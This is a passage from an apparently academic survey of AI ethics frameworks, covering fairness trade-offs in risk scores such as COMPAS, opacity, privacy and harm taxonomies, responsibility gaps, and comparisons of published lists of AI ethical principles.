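The finer lists above mostly deal with the decision process rather than its effects. Among the effects, "unfair outcome" has competing definitions, which is why the invented bank's score could be fair under one and unfair under another. A second example shows why such conflicts are so hard to avoid.

A tool marks people as high or low risk of committing another crime. It is applied to two groups of 100.

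| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Marked high risk | 80, of whom 48 reoffend (60%) | 20, of whom 12 reoffend (60%) |
| Marked low risk | 20, of whom 2 reoffend (10%) | 80, of whom 8 reoffend (10%) |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly marked high | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Reoffenders wrongly marked low | 2 of 50 (4%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

A judge can read the marks the same way for both groups, because "high" means a 60% chance of reoffending and "low" a 10% chance in each. But a member of the first group who will never reoffend is more than six times as likely to be wrongly marked high as her counterpart in the second.

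The same disagreement arose over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been marked high risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high mark predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two findings are connected. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of those marked high who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders marked low, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders marked high. Then

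FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula comes from counting. In a group of N people, the tool correctly marks pN(1 − FNR) reoffenders as high risk. For each of them, it wrongly marks (1 − PPV)/PPV others, which in the example is 0.4/0.6, or two for every three. The false positive rate is the number of people wrongly marked divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. This is 1 × 2/3 × 0.96 = 64% for the first group and 0.25 × 2/3 × 0.60 = 10% for the second.

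If positive predictive value is the same in two groups but prevalence differs, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, except in extreme cases such as a high score that is never wrong. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 defendants in one Florida county, of whom 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At least one of the two error rates therefore had to differ between these groups at any cut-off where positive predictive value was equal, as Northpointe claimed it was.

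Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores rather than for a single cut-off. They set three conditions. Among people with a given score, the share who reoffend must equal that score in each group. Reoffenders must have the same average score in both groups, and so must non-reoffenders. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at equal rates. If the tool in the example gives scores of 60% and 10%, it meets the first condition but fails the other two, because reoffenders average 58% in the first group and 40% in the second, and non-reoffenders average 42% and 15%. Even approximate versions of the conditions can hold together only if prediction is nearly perfect or the rates are nearly equal. The theorem also applies to scores that people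 assign, so replacing the software with experienced officials would not remove the conflict.

A court could decide to equalise one kind of error across the two groups. To cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly marked high in the first group from 64% to 10%, the tool would have to mark 27 more of them low. Because it cannot distinguish them from reoffenders with the same mark, it would have to pick people at random, and about 40 reoffenders would be marked low too. Nearly half of the people marked low in the first group would then reoffend, compared with 10% in the second. Leaving the marks unchanged also does harm, which Chouldechova calculates for a simple policy in which a high mark brings a longer sentence. If the difference is 12 months, non-reoffenders in the first group serve on average 12 × (0.64 − 0.10), or about six and a half months, more than those in the second.

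Neither theorem establishes which measure a court should prefer, and both take the record of who reoffended as given. Suresh and Guttag point out that the record for COMPAS consists of arrests and that police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely. Part of the gap between the recorded rates of 51% and 39% may therefore reflect differences in policing. A tool that predicts arrests equally accurately in both groups could predict crimes less accurately in one of them, so a court that relies on Northpointe's measure has to check for measurement bias first.

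Other definitions do not compare error rates. Individual fairness, as Suresh and Guttag summarize it, requires a system to treat people alike if they are alike in the ways that matter to the prediction. Under one causal definition, a decision is fair only if no chain of causes connects a protected characteristic to it. If Maria took her career break because families expect women to provide the care, such a chain runs from her sex to the refusal. The bank would then fail the causal test even if its error rates for men and women were identical.

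### Three kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) examines systems that classify or rank, such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scores. It distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the nature of machine learning at the scale where it is useful. Each blocks a different attempt to find out why Maria scored 24.

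Suppose the bank keeps its formula secret because competitors could copy it or applicants could manipulate it. A legislator can require publication or, if the bank's reasons are good, give an auditor access under a duty of confidence. Now suppose the bank publishes the code and Maria, an electrician, cannot read it. More disclosure won't help her, but wider technical education would, as would a journalist or adviser who can read the code for her.

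Finally, suppose the adviser is an expert but the model has thousands of interacting weights. Burrell's example is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might explain an 8 as two closed loops, but the network does not divide the task into steps of that kind, so inspecting its weights does not produce such an explanation. Publishing the model or training advisers does not solve this problem. The bank can use a simpler model, keep learned models out of decisions that people must be able to contest, or test from outside how changing an applicant's details affects the score.

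A bank that chooses a smaller model should check which people it serves worse. Suresh and Guttag cite experiments in which removing parts of a model reduced performance most on attributes that were rare in the data. A model with limited capacity keeps what it has learned about common cases. Shrinking a network does not necessarily make it easier to understand, but any simplification creates the same pressure to favor common cases, so simplifying a model to make it less opaque can introduce learning bias.

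The three forms can also hide one another. While the bank keeps its model secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the formula has five weights or five thousand, so the bank can blame complexity when the real obstacle is its refusal to disclose the model. Similarly, Danks and London note that developers often do not disclose their training data, so someone who sees only the finished model may never suspect that the data were skewed. An investigator therefore has reason to address secrecy first, even where complexity turns out to be the harder problem.

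### Privacy as a set of activities

Solove (2006), in *A taxonomy of privacy*, called privacy "a concept in disarray". He worried that when judges weigh privacy against free speech or security, privacy tends to lose because it is harder to state clearly. In 1960 the American legal scholar William Prosser had identified four wrongs that courts treated as breaches of privacy: intruding on someone's seclusion, publicising embarrassing facts, presenting someone in a false light, and exploiting a person's name or likeness. Solove thought this list too narrow because it covered only one branch of law and predated large databases.

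Daniel Solove sorted the activities that cause privacy problems rather than looking for the essence of privacy. Three of his four groups cover collecting, processing and passing on information. The fourth, invasion, covers interference with a person's solitude or decisions and need not involve information. A chart titled *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, on the website of Seton Hall University's law school, illustrates collection with a website that records a visitor's cursor movements (surveillance) and an employer who asks about marital status in an interview (interrogation).

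Solove's groups include a clear place for the theft at Maria's bank, which the Oxford map lacked. Leaving her application where a thief can copy it is "insecurity". Inferring from a two-year gap that she has a child is "aggregation", which means combining pieces of data to learn something that none of them shows alone. Passing her application to the bank's insurance arm without asking her would be "secondary use". The distinctions are useful here too because each problem has a different remedy, respectively better security, a limit on inferences, and a request for consent.

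Lee, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, asked how artificial intelligence has changed privacy problems. They used Solove's list as a baseline from before modern AI and compared it with reported incidents from a public database of 1,049 AI controversies, 364 of which carried a privacy label. Two coders discarded 21 of these that did not involve AI and 33 that posed no privacy risk to users, which left 310. To see what the label had missed, they read 69 of the 685 unlabelled cases and found 11 more, for a total of 321.

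For each incident, they judged whether AI had created the risk, worsened it or made no meaningful difference. AI creates a risk if its capabilities or requirements fundamentally make the risk possible. It worsens a risk if the root cause lies elsewhere but AI increases the scale, scope, frequency or intensity.

| Group | Solove's activities | What AI does, according to Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
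| Collection | Surveillance, interrogation | Worsens surveillance |
| Processing | Aggregation, identification, insecurity, secondary use, exclusion | Creates new forms of aggregation and identification, and a new category, physiognomy; worsens insecurity, secondary use and exclusion |
| Dissemination | Breach of confidentiality, disclosure, exposure, increased accessibility, blackmail, appropriation, distortion | Creates new forms of exposure, distortion and disclosure; worsens disclosure and increased accessibility |
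| Invasion | Intrusion, decisional interference | Worsens intrusion |

Surveillance was the most common risk, with 150 incidents, followed by identification with 124, though one incident could involve several risks. Much of the surveillance comes from collecting the large amounts of data that learned models need. South Korea's justice ministry, for example, tried to use photographs of over 100 million foreign nationals to build a system for screening travellers. Lee and colleagues argue that nobody would have much reason to collect so many photographs without software to sift them. New forms of exposure include pornographic fakes of real people, and new forms of distortion include fake recordings of celebrities making racist remarks, which people made with a voice generator.

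Physiognomy means inferring someone's character, emotions or social attributes from physical features. One example is a program that claims to detect sexual orientation from photographs. Barn placed such programs under misguided evidence, but privacy is also a reasonable category, since a correct inference reveals something the person may have wished to hide and an incorrect one spreads a falsehood about them. The counts of privacy problems and evidence problems therefore depend on which scheme the coder uses.

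Lee and colleagues tested their categories more thoroughly than most taxonomy builders do. After settling their disagreements on 132 cases, two coders independently sorted another 65. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and exceeded 0.8 for every category. Both coders were authors who had refined the definitions together, so newcomers might agree less. These scores cover only the type of risk, because the coders decided through discussion whether AI had created or worsened each one.

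That second judgement is less reliable. Lee and colleagues use the identification of people from poor images as an example of a risk that AI worsens, but later list it among the new types of identification that AI creates. This inconsistency weakens the division between worsened and created risks more than it weakens their main finding, that AI changed the privacy risk in 298 of the 321 incidents (93%). That percentage describes AI controversies that journalists noticed, so products that caused no controversy are not counted. The sample of unlabelled cases suggests that roughly 100 further privacy incidents went unread. The 11 that the coders found in the sample fit existing categories, which supports the list of categories but is little evidence of how common each one is.

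The new list has 12 categories, compared with Solove's 16. Lee and colleagues merged appropriation into distortion because the two always occurred together in the incidents they studied, and they left out interrogation, breach of confidentiality, blackmail and decisional interference. Dropping decisional interference is a loss for anyone who shares the Oxford group's concern with autonomy, because a recommender system that steers a person's choices no longer has an obvious category.

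The categories also show the limits of any single technical remedy. Differential privacy, for example, does not stop a shop camera from identifying customers. Lee and colleagues conclude that such methods address only some of the risks. These methods can also have side effects. Suresh and Guttag report that training with differential privacy reduces the influence of rare groups on a model and makes it less accurate for them.

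A more basic objection is that Solove did not define where privacy ends. He included problems that society recognises as privacy problems. *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, a critique in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that this approach enriched the field but blurred its boundaries, as privacy scholars came to study manipulation of consumers and even algorithmic bias. Solove can reply that every definition tried so far was too broad or too narrow. The loose boundary may matter little to a lawyer choosing a remedy, but it causes more trouble for someone comparing taxonomies, because a refusal based on an inferred pregnancy could count as a privacy problem, a bias problem or both.

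### Barriers to accountability and gaps in responsibility

On the Oxford map, traceability combines finding the cause of a harm with finding who is responsible. Nissenbaum had already asked why the second task fails, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. She described four barriers:

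- Many hands: so many people contribute to a system that no one person seems to have caused the harm.
- Bugs: people regard faults in software as inevitable, and therefore as nobody's fault.
- The computer as scapegoat: staff blame the machine, which cannot answer for anything.
- Ownership without liability: companies claim the rights of owners over their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does.

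The barriers call for different measures. Clear standards of care let an outsider distinguish an unavoidable bug from a careless one. Strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm without proof of fault, addresses the ownership barrier and gives the producer a reason to work out who among the many hands was at fault. But Nissenbaum stressed that compensation is not the same as accountability, since a bank could pay Maria for her lost season without giving her an explanation.

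*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), co-written with Nissenbaum, revisits Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability for machine learning. It combines her moral analysis of blame with a relational account of who owes an explanation to whom and who may impose consequences. The problem of many hands has grown, because a developer may rely on data, tools and trained models from other organisations. The use of bugs as an excuse has also changed, because a wrong result from ordinary software usually means the software contains a mistake, while a learned model makes some errors even when its code works as intended.

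Maria's refusal is an error of this kind. With a limit of 20%, the bank was bound to refuse some people who would have repaid, and it could have estimated how many before it received any applications. An error rate that managers know about and accept is a policy, so calling the individual errors bugs hides the decision to accept them.

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns its own behaviour, its makers and users may be unable to predict or control it, so nobody can fairly be blamed for it. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci call this the culpability gap and add three others, because people want more from responsibility than someone to blame.

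| Gap | What is missing | In a case like Maria's |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Nobody intended or foresaw the penalty for carers |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to understand and explain their own actions | The loan officer cannot say why he refused her |
| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies to citizens | A state lender cannot justify its refusals to parliament |
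| Active responsibility | Awareness of one's duties, and the ability and will to fulfil them | No one on the team thought it was their job to check how carers fared |

Their answer is to design the whole system, including its users and institutions, for "meaningful human control". The system should respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person involved should understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. Keeping a person in the process is not enough, since a loan officer who approves every recommendation without understanding any of them would not meet the second requirement.

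Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that there seems to be one because responsibility is understood too narrowly. When nobody meets the conditions for full blame, he says, people can still demand answers or impose consequences, and these practices adapt to new technology as they have to other unfamiliar agents. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps: what is the problem?* (2022), doubts that such gaps would be a serious objection to the technology even if they existed.

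The denial is most convincing about culpability. If a routine check would have revealed the penalty for carers, the bank was negligent in not running one, even if nobody foresaw the penalty. A true culpability gap requires a harm that careful people could not have foreseen, and it is unclear how such a harm from AI differs from any other accident. The argument is weaker against the other three gaps. Tigard's reply relies on people being able to demand answers, but a loan officer who cannot understand the score cannot give an answer, even if he clearly owes one. Floridi's proposal to hold everyone who contributed to an outcome fully responsible by default would help with active responsibility, because it gives the analyst and the manager a reason to look for problems, but it would not make the model easier to explain.

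The gaps in moral and public accountability are therefore partly the same problem as Burrell's opacity, seen from the position of the person who owes the explanation. A scheme with separate categories for opacity and accountability will count the loan officer's failure to explain twice unless it has a rule for telling the two categories apart. One workable rule is to imagine that the bank gave the officer a formula he could read. The problem is opacity if he could then answer, and accountability if he would still say that the analyst should explain.

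## Lists of ethical principles

The Oxford map and the finer classifications of bias, opacity, privacy and responsibility start from what goes wrong. In the late 2010s, companies, governments and campaigners addressed many of the same concerns with lists of principles that a system or its makers ought to respect. They responded to inscrutable evidence with a principle of transparency, and to unfair outcomes with a principle of fairness. Such a list is easier to endorse, because a bank can commit to fairness without admitting that it has treated anyone unfairly. But it is less useful for finding a fault, because Maria's refusal may breach the same principle of fairness whether the cause is misleading records or a strict limit.

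Lists of ethical principles appeared so quickly that researchers began to compare them. Jessica Fjeld, who led one of the comparisons, recalls hearing about a new set "every other day" in early 2018 (*Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, Berkman Klein Center, 2020). She recognised some of the vocabulary each time but could not tell how similar the lists were.

### Four attempts to combine the lists

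Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gathered 84 documents in five languages from link collections, web searches and reference lists. One researcher tagged the text with 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped these 1,180 codes into 13 categories, which they merged into 11.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Terms that count towards it |
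|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 8, including explainability and disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 16, including non-bias, diversity and redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | 9, including safety and security |
| Responsibility | 60 | 4, including accountability and liability |
| Privacy | 47 | 2 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | 6, including well-being and peace |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 7, including consent and choice |
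| Trust | 28 | 1 |
| Sustainability | 14 | 4, including energy |
| Dignity | 13 | 1 |
| Solidarity | 6 | 3, including social security |

No principle appears in every document, and only the first five appear in more than half. Jobin and colleagues see an emerging convergence on those five. But the ranking partly reflects how broad the categories are. A document counts towards justice if it raises any of 16 ideas, such as consistency or accessibility, but towards dignity only if it mentions dignity.

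*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) compared 36 documents and found eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all of them, privacy and accountability in 97% each, and transparency and explainability in 94%. The other themes were safety and security (81%), professional responsibility (78%), and human control of technology and the promotion of human values (69% each).

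*A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) starts from the four principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Floridi and Cowls compared these with 47 principles from six prominent documents and concluded that AI needs a fifth, explicability. It combines intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works).

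They report that the five capture all 47. They had already excluded five of the 23 principles from a 2017 conference at Asilomar and five of the eight tenets of the Partnership on AI, a group of companies, academics and civil society organisations. These ten might have fitted less well. Categories as broad as doing good and avoiding harm can also cover almost any principle, so full coverage was not hard to achieve.

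*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of the four syntheses, covering 200 documents from 37 countries. Each team member coded a share of the documents, and one person then reviewed all the coding. The team kept a principle as a separate category if the documents cited it more than ten times and it could not be folded into another category without redefining it. This rule produced 17 principles, including some that the earlier syntheses had no category for, such as children's rights, labour rights, intellectual property and truthfulness. Having a single reviewer makes the coding more consistent, but it does not show whether a second person would have coded the documents the same way.

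### Why the totals differ

The four syntheses list five, eight, eleven and seventeen principles, although they cover many of the same documents. The 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed include all six that Floridi and Cowls used. The counts differ mostly because the teams merged different ideas.

| Idea | Floridi and Cowls (5) | Fjeld and colleagues (8) | Jobin and colleagues (11) | Corrêa and colleagues (17) |
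|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explanation | Explicability | Transparency and explainability | Transparency | Transparency, with auditability |
| Accountability | Explicability | Accountability, apart from professional responsibility | Responsibility | Accountability and liability |
| Safety | Non-maleficence | Safety and security | Non-maleficence | Reliability and safety |
| Avoiding harm in general | Non-maleficence | No separate theme | Non-maleficence | Merged with doing good |
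| Privacy | Non-maleficence | Privacy | Privacy | Privacy |
| Trust | No separate principle | No separate theme | Trust | Reliability and safety |

None of these schemes just subdivides the categories of another. Corrêa and colleagues have the most categories, yet they merge doing good with avoiding harm, which Floridi and Cowls insist are distinct. A reader therefore cannot convert one scheme's counts into another's by adding categories together.

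Merging principles can also change which one ranks first. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 guidelines on 22 issues and counted transparency and explainability separately. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appear in 17 guidelines, and transparency appears in 15. Explainability appears in 10, including three that Hagendorff did not mark for transparency. If Hagendorff had merged transparency and explainability, as Jobin and colleagues did, the combined category would have ranked first, with 18 guidelines.

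The rest of the disagreement comes from the choice of documents and from what counts as a mention. Privacy is the clearest example because every synthesis except Floridi and Cowls' gives it its own category. It appears in 56% of Jobin and colleagues' documents but 97% of Fjeld's. Corrêa and colleagues found 137 descriptions of it in 200 documents, or 69% if each comes from a different document. Hagendorff counted an issue only if a guideline discussed it for at least a paragraph, except in guidelines made up entirely of brief mentions.

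The same document can fall under different principles in different lists. In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, published a statement with a principle called "Justice, equity and solidarity". Under this principle, the group calls for equal access to the benefits of AI and for the defence of "systems of mutual assistance such as in social insurance and healthcare". Floridi and Cowls count this under justice. Jobin and colleagues have a separate category for solidarity, where they cite the group's warning in the same statement that collecting data about individuals may encourage "radical individualism".

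The statement also includes a principle of sustainability, under which AI should preserve "a good environment for future generations". Floridi and Cowls treat this as a broad form of beneficence, while Jobin and colleagues cite the statement on the environment under both sustainability and beneficence. Neither classification is a mistake, but they support different conclusions. Jobin and colleagues can report that only six documents mention solidarity and call it underrepresented, whereas a scheme of five principles places solidarity under justice, which looks well represented.

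Some of the apparent agreement has a common origin. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues had already proposed the same five principles in *AI4People* (2018), and both Jobin and colleagues and Hagendorff included that report in their reviews. Floridi also sat on the European Commission's expert group, which largely adopted the framework in its guidelines, and those guidelines influenced the OECD's principles. Vayena co-wrote both the 2018 report and the synthesis of 84 documents. None of this is improper, but lists that borrow from one another are weaker evidence of consensus than lists written independently.

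### From concerns to principles to tools

*From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) aims to help developers act on the principles. It begins with a table of the six Oxford concerns, then adopts the five principles and translates each into requirements. For example, justice includes avoiding unfair bias and providing redress when things go wrong.

The lists do not match each concern on the Oxford map with a principle, and they lose some of the map's distinctions. Accuracy and data quality, which the map treats as questions of evidence, become requirements of non-maleficence. Bias in data also falls under justice, so the same fault can appear under two principles. Traceability, which on the map includes finding who is responsible, becomes a requirement to document the data and processes behind a decision. For example, Maria's bank could keep perfect records of how it built the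 model without making anyone answerable for her refusal.

Morley and colleagues then drew a grid with the five principles as rows and seven stages of development as columns, from the business case to monitoring after release. They searched for methods and tools to fill its 35 cells and reviewed 425 sources. The grid filled unevenly:

- Explicability at the testing stage had the widest choice, mostly statistical methods for explaining a model's output after the fact.
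- Tools for beneficence were almost all for the planning stages.
- The column for deployment, when a system goes live, was very sparse. Few tools assessed effects on individuals, and even fewer assessed effects on society.
- Most of the tools came with little help on how to use them, and those with published code often required considerable skill.

Morley and colleagues suggest that explanation attracted so much work because it looks like a problem mathematics can solve, and because it seems to serve the other four principles. They doubt that the resulting tools serve those principles. One popular method identifies what change in a rejected applicant's details would have led to acceptance. A lender who refused a mortgage because of the applicant's gender could truthfully tell her that a much higher income would have been enough, and never mention gender. Maria's bank could likewise use this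 explicability tool to hide a breach of justice, by telling her to ask for a smaller loan without mentioning her career break.

The gaps in the grid are a rough guide to where tools were scarce in 2019. Morley and colleagues left out tools for particular industries and had no access to those that companies keep private. They also accept that other principles and requirements would have produced a different grid. The matching of published lists to the five principles was also loose. The European Commission's expert group named four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Morley and colleagues put "respect for human autonomy" in the row for beneficence and left the row for autonomy empty, while Floridi and Cowls marked all five principles as present in the same list.

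### Agreement on words and disagreement on meaning

Brent Mittelstadt, who led the work on the Oxford map, criticises the principle lists in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He argues that terms such as "fairness" and "dignity" are "essentially contested concepts". People can reasonably disagree about what they mean, and the different meanings lead to different requirements in practice. In the dispute over COMPAS, for example, ProPublica and Northpointe could both have signed a commitment to fairness while disagreeing about what it required. Even when people broadly agree on a principle, each step from it to a particular rule therefore needs its own defence.

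The syntheses contain evidence that documents can name the same principle and disagree about it. Jobin and colleagues found that documents rarely define responsibility and that they assign it variously to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Some documents call for building public trust in AI, while one warns against too much of it. Fjeld and colleagues found a sharper conflict over privacy. A 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards allows for AI to obtain more information about people than they have consented to share, while an Indian strategy paper calls for the population to learn enough to give effective consent. Coders would correctly record "privacy" for both, and even perfect agreement among them would not reveal the conflict, because they classify a document's topic and not its position.

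Mittelstadt also argues that principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks:

- Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and owe duties to the patient. Developers in private companies answer mainly to shareholders.
- Medicine has a long professional history, with detailed accounts of what a good doctor does.
- Hospitals and professional bodies have tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees and reviews of hard cases.
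- Law and professional sanctions hold doctors to account.

Defenders of the lists can answer that medicine needed time too. The American Medical Association's first code, of 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. Respect for their autonomy came much later, and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study prompted some of the reforms. Mittelstadt accepts this history, and also that vague terms can at best let people adapt a principle to its setting. He would consider the principled approach a success if it led to regulation that gives developers clear duties towards the people their systems affect. The EU AI Act has since created legal duties for developers, but the difference in aims remains. Maria is the bank's customer, but the analyst who fitted the model has no duty to her comparable to a doctor's duty to a patient.

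*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts that principles are vague but proposes using a company's own declared principles as the standard for an internal audit before the company releases a model. This makes the list useful even without a shared meaning, because the auditors have to decide what "fair" requires of the system they are auditing. It also lets the company set its own standard, so the audit would ignore workers if the company had never promised to consider them.

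Morley and colleagues also defend the shared vocabulary because it gives people from different fields a basis for setting expectations, but they call the consensus "fragile". The lists have gaps and use different terms. They also had no legal force, so a country or company could switch to a more convenient set.

### What the lists leave out

Hagendorff criticizes the guidelines for the subjects they leave out. Of the 21, eight discuss the future of employment, two discuss the protection of whistleblowers, and one discusses the hidden costs of AI (the work of labelling data and moderating content, and the use of energy and other resources). Only the Montréal Declaration, which came out of a university forum, addresses democratic control of AI systems.

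Hagendorff observes that the most common issues, such as accountability, privacy and fairness, are those for which engineers have technical fixes. He connects this with who wrote the guidelines. Women made up 37% of the named authors, and he argues that the lists reflect a "male" ethics of rules and calculation, neglecting care and social relationships. His best examples of a wider view are the reports of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation led mainly by women.

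The evidence for the gender explanation is thin. Many of the guidelines name no authors. Length may also matter, since the AI Now reports run to between 11,000 and 26,000 words and Microsoft's principles to 75, and a longer document has more room to discuss labour and the environment, whoever writes it. The point about technical fixes is more convincing, because it matches the crowded cell that Morley and colleagues found for explicability.

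Hagendorff goes too far when he claims that none of the 21 guidelines he reviews discusses the danger of a malevolent general AI or threats to human existence. One of them, the Asilomar principles, warns about AI that recursively improves itself, as Floridi and Cowls point out.

Some of the missing subjects do appear in the lists, but under other headings. In Jobin and colleagues' synthesis, the effect of AI on jobs comes up under justice, sustainability and solidarity. The concentration of power appears under beneficence, because OpenAI commits in its charter to minimising it. The synthesis gives no count for either subject because neither has its own category. Corrêa and colleagues created a category for labour rights, and 52% of their documents deal with both short-term and longer-term problems. However, they define longer-term problems so broadly, from lost jobs and environmental damage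 to autonomous weapons and human extinction, that the figure cannot show how many documents discuss any one of them.

The countries a review covers may matter as much as the categories it uses. Jobin and colleagues had no documents from individual African or South American countries. Corrêa and colleagues had more than twice as many documents, but only one came from Africa and seven from Latin America. They note that 17 of the African Union's 55 members have laws on privacy and data protection, so a search for AI guidelines misses rules that exist in another form. The convergence is mainly among institutions in Europe, North America and East Asia.

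### Whether the agreement lasted

Corrêa and colleagues' synthesis is the most recent of the four, but 64.5% of its documents date from 2017 to 2019, so it largely shows what institutions agreed on before most people had used a chatbot. Evidence for 2025 and 2026 is sparse, and recent work often starts from the older lists without checking whether they are still widely accepted. For example, *The generative AI ethics landscape as seen by Chinese middle school students* (2026) uses official lists from 2019 to 2021 as background for a study of what pupils think.

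Even then, those official lists did not share a common set of principles. The European expert group had four, while guidance from the United States government in 2020 and a UNESCO recommendation in 2021 had ten each. The American list included public participation and scientific integrity, neither of which has a separate category in any of the four syntheses. Ienca and Vayena (2020), who had also worked on the synthesis of 84 documents, mapped such documents for the Council of Europe. They described their starting point as an apparent agreement that AI should be ethical and a debate about what that means and requires.

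## A taxonomy of harms to people and societies

Taxonomies of harm start with who could be made worse off and in what way. A bank can endorse fairness without considering either. The much-cited taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues sorts harms into five types, two of which come from a distinction that four researchers drew in 2017.

### Withholding resources and portraying groups

In the conference paper *The Problem With Bias*, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished allocative harms from representational harms. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds opportunities or resources, such as jobs or loans, from a group. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group in a way that demeans, stereotypes or erases it.

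*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which Barocas and Wallach later co-wrote, helps to explain why the second term was needed. It points out that early research on fairness concentrated on decisions about employment, credit and housing. Software that labels photographs or ranks search results seldom makes such decisions, so an auditor looking for lost jobs and loans would find little wrong with it. But its output can change what people believe about a group, and so the group's standing in society. For example, image searches for "doctor" returned more men than women, and searches for "Black girls" returned pornographic websites when searches for "white girls" did not.

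Crawford brought the distinction to a larger audience in a 2017 keynote at a machine-learning conference. Gizmodo reported that she contrasted the technical meaning of bias, an error in estimation or sampling, with unequal effects on different populations, which researchers discussed less. According to a summary by the technology publisher Packt, she said that allocation happens at a definite moment and is easy to count, while representation changes attitudes slowly and is harder to track. The summary also describes representation as the root of allocative harm. That could be true at Maria's bank, if loan officers once thought carers unreliable and lent to so few that the records contain little evidence to the contrary. It is too strong as a general rule, because a sampling error can lead a bank to deny loans to a group even if nobody thinks badly of its members.

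### How the taxonomy was built

In February 2022, Shelby and colleagues searched a database of computing research for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and "data harm". They found 118 papers, which fell to 85 once duplicates were removed. They added 125 more sources by following citations and searching the output of campaign groups and professional bodies. They then excluded 38 sources that were off-topic or unavailable in full, which left 172.

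Two researchers independently recorded how each source described harm, adding a new code for each harm not yet on their list. The team merged codes that meant the same thing, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", and grouped the remaining codes into themes. When several terms could name a theme, they usually chose the most cited one that could cover the others. Their method allows for the influence of researchers' own standpoints on their reading, so another team could reasonably have grouped the harms differently.

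Keeping established terms makes the taxonomy easier to adopt, but it also preserves older categories. The review's search phrases included "allocative harm" and "representational harm", so it was bound to find papers that used them. Shelby and colleagues took these two types, and quality-of-service harm, from machine-learning research, where researchers already agreed on the terms. The interpersonal and societal types emerged during the analysis. The taxonomy is therefore a good record of how computing researchers talk about harm, but weak evidence that the older categories are the best ones.

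Shelby and colleagues also acknowledge that their sources are mostly academic, in English and Western in outlook, and omit much of the work of community campaigners. A harm that people complain about but no researcher has written up would be missing.

### Five types and twenty sub-types

| Type | Sub-type | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping | Output reflects fixed beliefs about what members of a group are like |
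| | Demeaning | Output casts a group as lower in status or less worthy of respect |
| | Erasing | People or things associated with a group rarely or never appear |
| | Alienating | A system ignores the relevance of group membership to what it depicts |
| | Denying self-identification | A system assigns people to groups without their knowledge or consent |
| | Reifying categories | A system treats social categories as natural and fixed |
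| Allocative | Opportunity loss | People lose access to housing, work, services or information |
| | Economic loss | People lose money or income |
| Quality of service | Alienation | People feel estranged by a product that fails for people like them |
| | Increased labour | They must make more effort to get the same result |
| | Service or benefit loss | They get less from the product, or nothing |
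| Interpersonal | Loss of agency or control | Profiling or selected content reduces people's autonomy |
| | Technology-facilitated violence | Someone uses a system to stalk, harass or coerce |
| | Diminished health and well-being | People suffer physical, emotional or reputational damage |
| | Privacy violation | Data flows, surveillance or inferences intrude on people |
| Societal | Information harms | Falsehoods spread, or dominant views crowd out other knowledge |
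| | Cultural harms | A culture loses property, stability or values |
| | Political and civic harms | Elections, rights or legal institutions suffer |
| | Macro socio-economic harms | Inequality grows, or workers face exploitation or lose their jobs |
| | Environmental harms | Natural resources run down, or pollution damages them |

There are 20 sub-types in all, although the study of storytelling and healthcare AI used a list of 17.

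Latanya Sweeney found an example of representational harm in a 2013 study of online advertising. Searches for first names associated with Black people returned a greater share of adverts containing the word "arrest" than searches for names associated with white people. This pattern is demeaning because it associates Black people with crime, even if nobody who sees the adverts acts on them.

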